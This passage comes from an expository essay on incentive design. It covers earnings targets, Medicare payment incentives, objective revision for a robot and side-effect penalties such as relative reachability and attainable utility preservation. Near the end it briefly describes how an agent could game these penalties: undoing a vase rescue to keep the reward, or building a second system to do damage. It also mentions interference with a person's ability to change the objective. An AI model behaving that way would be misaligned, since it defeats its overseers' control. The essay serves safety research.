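| 0 | 3 | 8 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 6.7 | 2.7 |
| 4 | 1 | 5.3 | 3.3 |
| 6 or more | 0 | 4 | 4 |

So an employer who is confident that a unit of care is worth at least twice as much as a unit of effort on parts should pay a flat wage. This requires a rough judgement about value but no measurement of care. The employer gives up half the output that a bonus of 3 would have produced.

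Loosening a target, unlike shrinking a bonus, may only change which companies feel the pressure. If analysts forecast earnings of 95 cents a share instead of $1.00, a company heading for 99 cents no longer has a reason to cut safety training, but a company heading for 94 cents now does. If the reward rose gradually with earnings, the cent that meets the forecast would be worth no more than any other. But investors set much of this reward through the share price, so a company can't make it gradual just by changing its managers' bonuses.

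Medicare weakened an incentive during the pandemic by removing the penalty. For operations between the end of January 2020 and March 2021, hospitals could still earn bonuses but did not have to repay Medicare if they exceeded the target. Bonuses tripled, and the programme's savings turned into the $95 million loss in the table above. This change is hard to separate from the effects of the pandemic itself, which led hospitals in both groups to send fewer patients to nursing homes. Weakening the incentive would have cost less if Medicare had also reduced the bonuses.

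Removing a reward does little if people have other reasons to do what it rewarded, as curl's maintainers found when reports kept arriving after the bug bounty ended.

### Revising the objective

Someone can also keep changing the objective instead of weakening it. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell examine this in the model where a robot optimises only some of the attributes a person cares about. At regular intervals, the person sees the state of the world and either gives the robot a new objective or switches it off.

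Without further assumptions, checking on the robot achieves nothing, because a wasteful robot could do great damage before the first check, and the only safe choice is to switch it off immediately. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume an efficient robot, which reduces an unmeasured attribute only as much as it must to raise a measured one.

The person then has to choose the right attributes for the objective. Let U be utility and C the constraint on what is possible. The *sensitivity* of attribute sᵢ is

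(∂U/∂sᵢ) / (∂C/∂sᵢ),

which is the utility gained by using a little more of the available room on that attribute. If the objective can include only J attributes, the person should pick the J with the highest sensitivities. Any resources the robot moves will then go from attributes that matter less at the moment to ones that matter more. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that, close enough to the current state, every gain in such an objective is also a gain in utility. The person can repeat the process as long as the robot doesn't move too far between checks.

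In the content-recommendation example, the sensitivity of each attribute is 1 divided by twice its level, because utility is a plain sum and the constraint is a sum of squares. At the starting point (1, 1, 7, 7), this is 0.5 for revenue (A) and engagement (B) but 0.07 for diversity (C) and well-being (D), so A + B is the right objective at first. When the levels reach (5, 5, 5, 5), all four sensitivities are equal, and the person should stop optimizing A + B.

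| What the robot does from (1, 1, 7, 7) | Final state | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| Raises A + B without limit | (7.07, 7.07, 0, 0) | 14.1 |
| Raises A + B but holds C and D fixed | (1, 1, 7, 7) | 16 |
| Follows a regularly updated objective | From (4.1, 4.1, 4.1, 7) to (5, 5, 5, 5) | 19.4 to 20 |

The last row gives a range because the robot might take everything from C and leave D at 7. Once A, B and C are level, no two attributes stand out as the most sensitive, so the guarantee no longer holds. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell solve this by combining two methods. The person puts the most and least sensitive attributes in the objective, here A and D, and the robot holds the others fixed. Repeating this leads to the best possible state.

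In the second row, holding C and D at 7 uses 98 of the available 100, so there is no room to improve A or B. Protecting everything outside the objective works well when there is slack, as in the example that started at (1, 1, 1, 1), but it can block all progress when there isn't.

Regular updating demands a lot of the person, who has to see every attribute, including any that the objective omits, know roughly how much each one matters, and check before the robot has changed much. In the corrosion example, an observer who sees only the machine's output cannot do this, however often the company revises the target. If a roof takes three years to leak, yearly reviews will also catch the problem too late unless somebody inspects the roof itself. The robot must also not interfere with the person's ability to change its objective.

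Medicare's programme offers a rough practical parallel. In 2021 Medicare announced new target prices based on one recent year of claims instead of three, with adjustments for patients' age, health and poverty. The programme saved money in the next two years. Medicare also made participation compulsory again and added outpatient operations, so the revised targets may explain only part of the improvement.

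### Penalising side effects

Someone who cannot list every variable outside the objective might penalise an AI system for changing the world more than it needs to. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's result for a robot that holds everything else fixed gives this idea some support, but they warn that it is hard to protect a large and unknown set of attributes. Researchers have proposed two well-known formulas meant to protect these attributes without a list of what people value.

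*Relative reachability*, which Victoria Krakovna and colleagues introduced in 2018, penalises an agent for making states of the world harder to reach. Let s be the current state and b a baseline, such as the state the world would be in if the agent had done nothing. Let R(x, y) be γ to the power of the number of steps needed to get from x to y, with γ slightly below 1, or zero if y is out of reach. The agent's reward becomes

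task reward − β × average over all states y of max(R(b, y) − R(s, y), 0).

Suppose a vase can be on a table, on a shelf or broken. It starts on the table, and γ is 0.9. If the robot moves the vase to the shelf, putting it back takes one step, and the average loss is 0.1/3, or about 0.03. If the robot breaks the vase, it can't return the vase to the table or the shelf, and the average loss is (1 + 0.9)/3, or about 0.63. If breaking the vase saves time worth 1 point, any β above about 1.6 makes the robot go round it.

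*Attainable utility preservation*, from Alexander Turner and colleagues, considers goals instead of states. The designers choose n auxiliary goals, which can be random. Let Qᵢ(s, a) be how well the agent could pursue goal i after taking action a in state s, and let ∅ mean doing nothing. The penalty is

(λ/n) × Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|.

Here λ sets the strength of the penalty. A robot that breaks the vase loses the ability to pursue any goal that needs an intact vase. The formula takes the absolute difference, so it also penalises large gains in ability. This is meant to discourage an agent from acquiring power it doesn't need.

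Both methods depend on the baseline. If it is the world's starting state, the agent has a reason to stop other people from changing things, even if someone just wants to move a vase. If it is a world in which the agent never acted, the agent may undo its own good work. A robot rewarded for rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt could collect the reward and then put the vase back on the belt, because the vase would have broken if the robot had never acted. Comparing each action with doing nothing at that moment avoids this, but it can miss delayed damage unless the designers also simulate what happens later.

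An agent can also get round a penalty on changes to its own abilities, for example by building a second system that does the damage while the agent's own options stay the same. A more ordinary problem is that harm to other people may hardly affect what the agent can do. A coding agent that takes up a reviewer's whole afternoon can still pursue almost any goal it could pursue in the morning, so attainable utility preservation would barely penalize it.

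The early tests used small grids. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* then applied attainable utility preservation to SafeLife, where a penalty based on a single random goal let agents complete their tasks while avoiding many side effects. This is encouraging because nobody had told the agents which patterns to protect. But SafeLife is a game with a clear "do nothing" action and a simulator that can be run millions of times. An agent working with email and customer records has neither, and it is not yet known how well these formulas would work for today's language models. A list of authorised changes, like the one researchers used to test office agents, is easier to apply but protects only against changes that somebody records.

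### What each remedy requires someone to know

| Remedy | What someone has to know | Where the harm may go instead |
|---|---|---|
| Widening the boundary | How to record the outside cost in the same account | Short leases, unpaid carers, patients whom hospitals avoid |
| Charging for the harm | Roughly how large it is and whose policy causes it | Places without the charge, or harm that nobody reports |
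| Limiting submissions | That each one takes reviewers' time | A larger number of submitters |
| Weakening the incentive | Roughly how valuable the neglected work is | Lost output |
| Revising the objective | The current state of everything important | Variables that nobody observes |
| Penalising side effects | A sensible baseline and what the agent could do from it | People whose losses leave the agent's options unchanged |

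A company can use almost any of these remedies to protect reviewers' time, because minutes are easy to record. Fewer of them work for hidden corrosion. Regular updating fails unless someone inspects the machine, but liability can still work if the department responsible still exists and can pay, because everyone notices when the machine breaks.

The loss of mentoring that developers reported is even harder to insure against. A company has no record of the conversations that didn't happen, no price for them and no single event that would trigger a claim. It could start keeping records of mentoring, but they would take years to become useful. In the meantime, it could reduce the reward for merged changes, though it would then get fewer of them.
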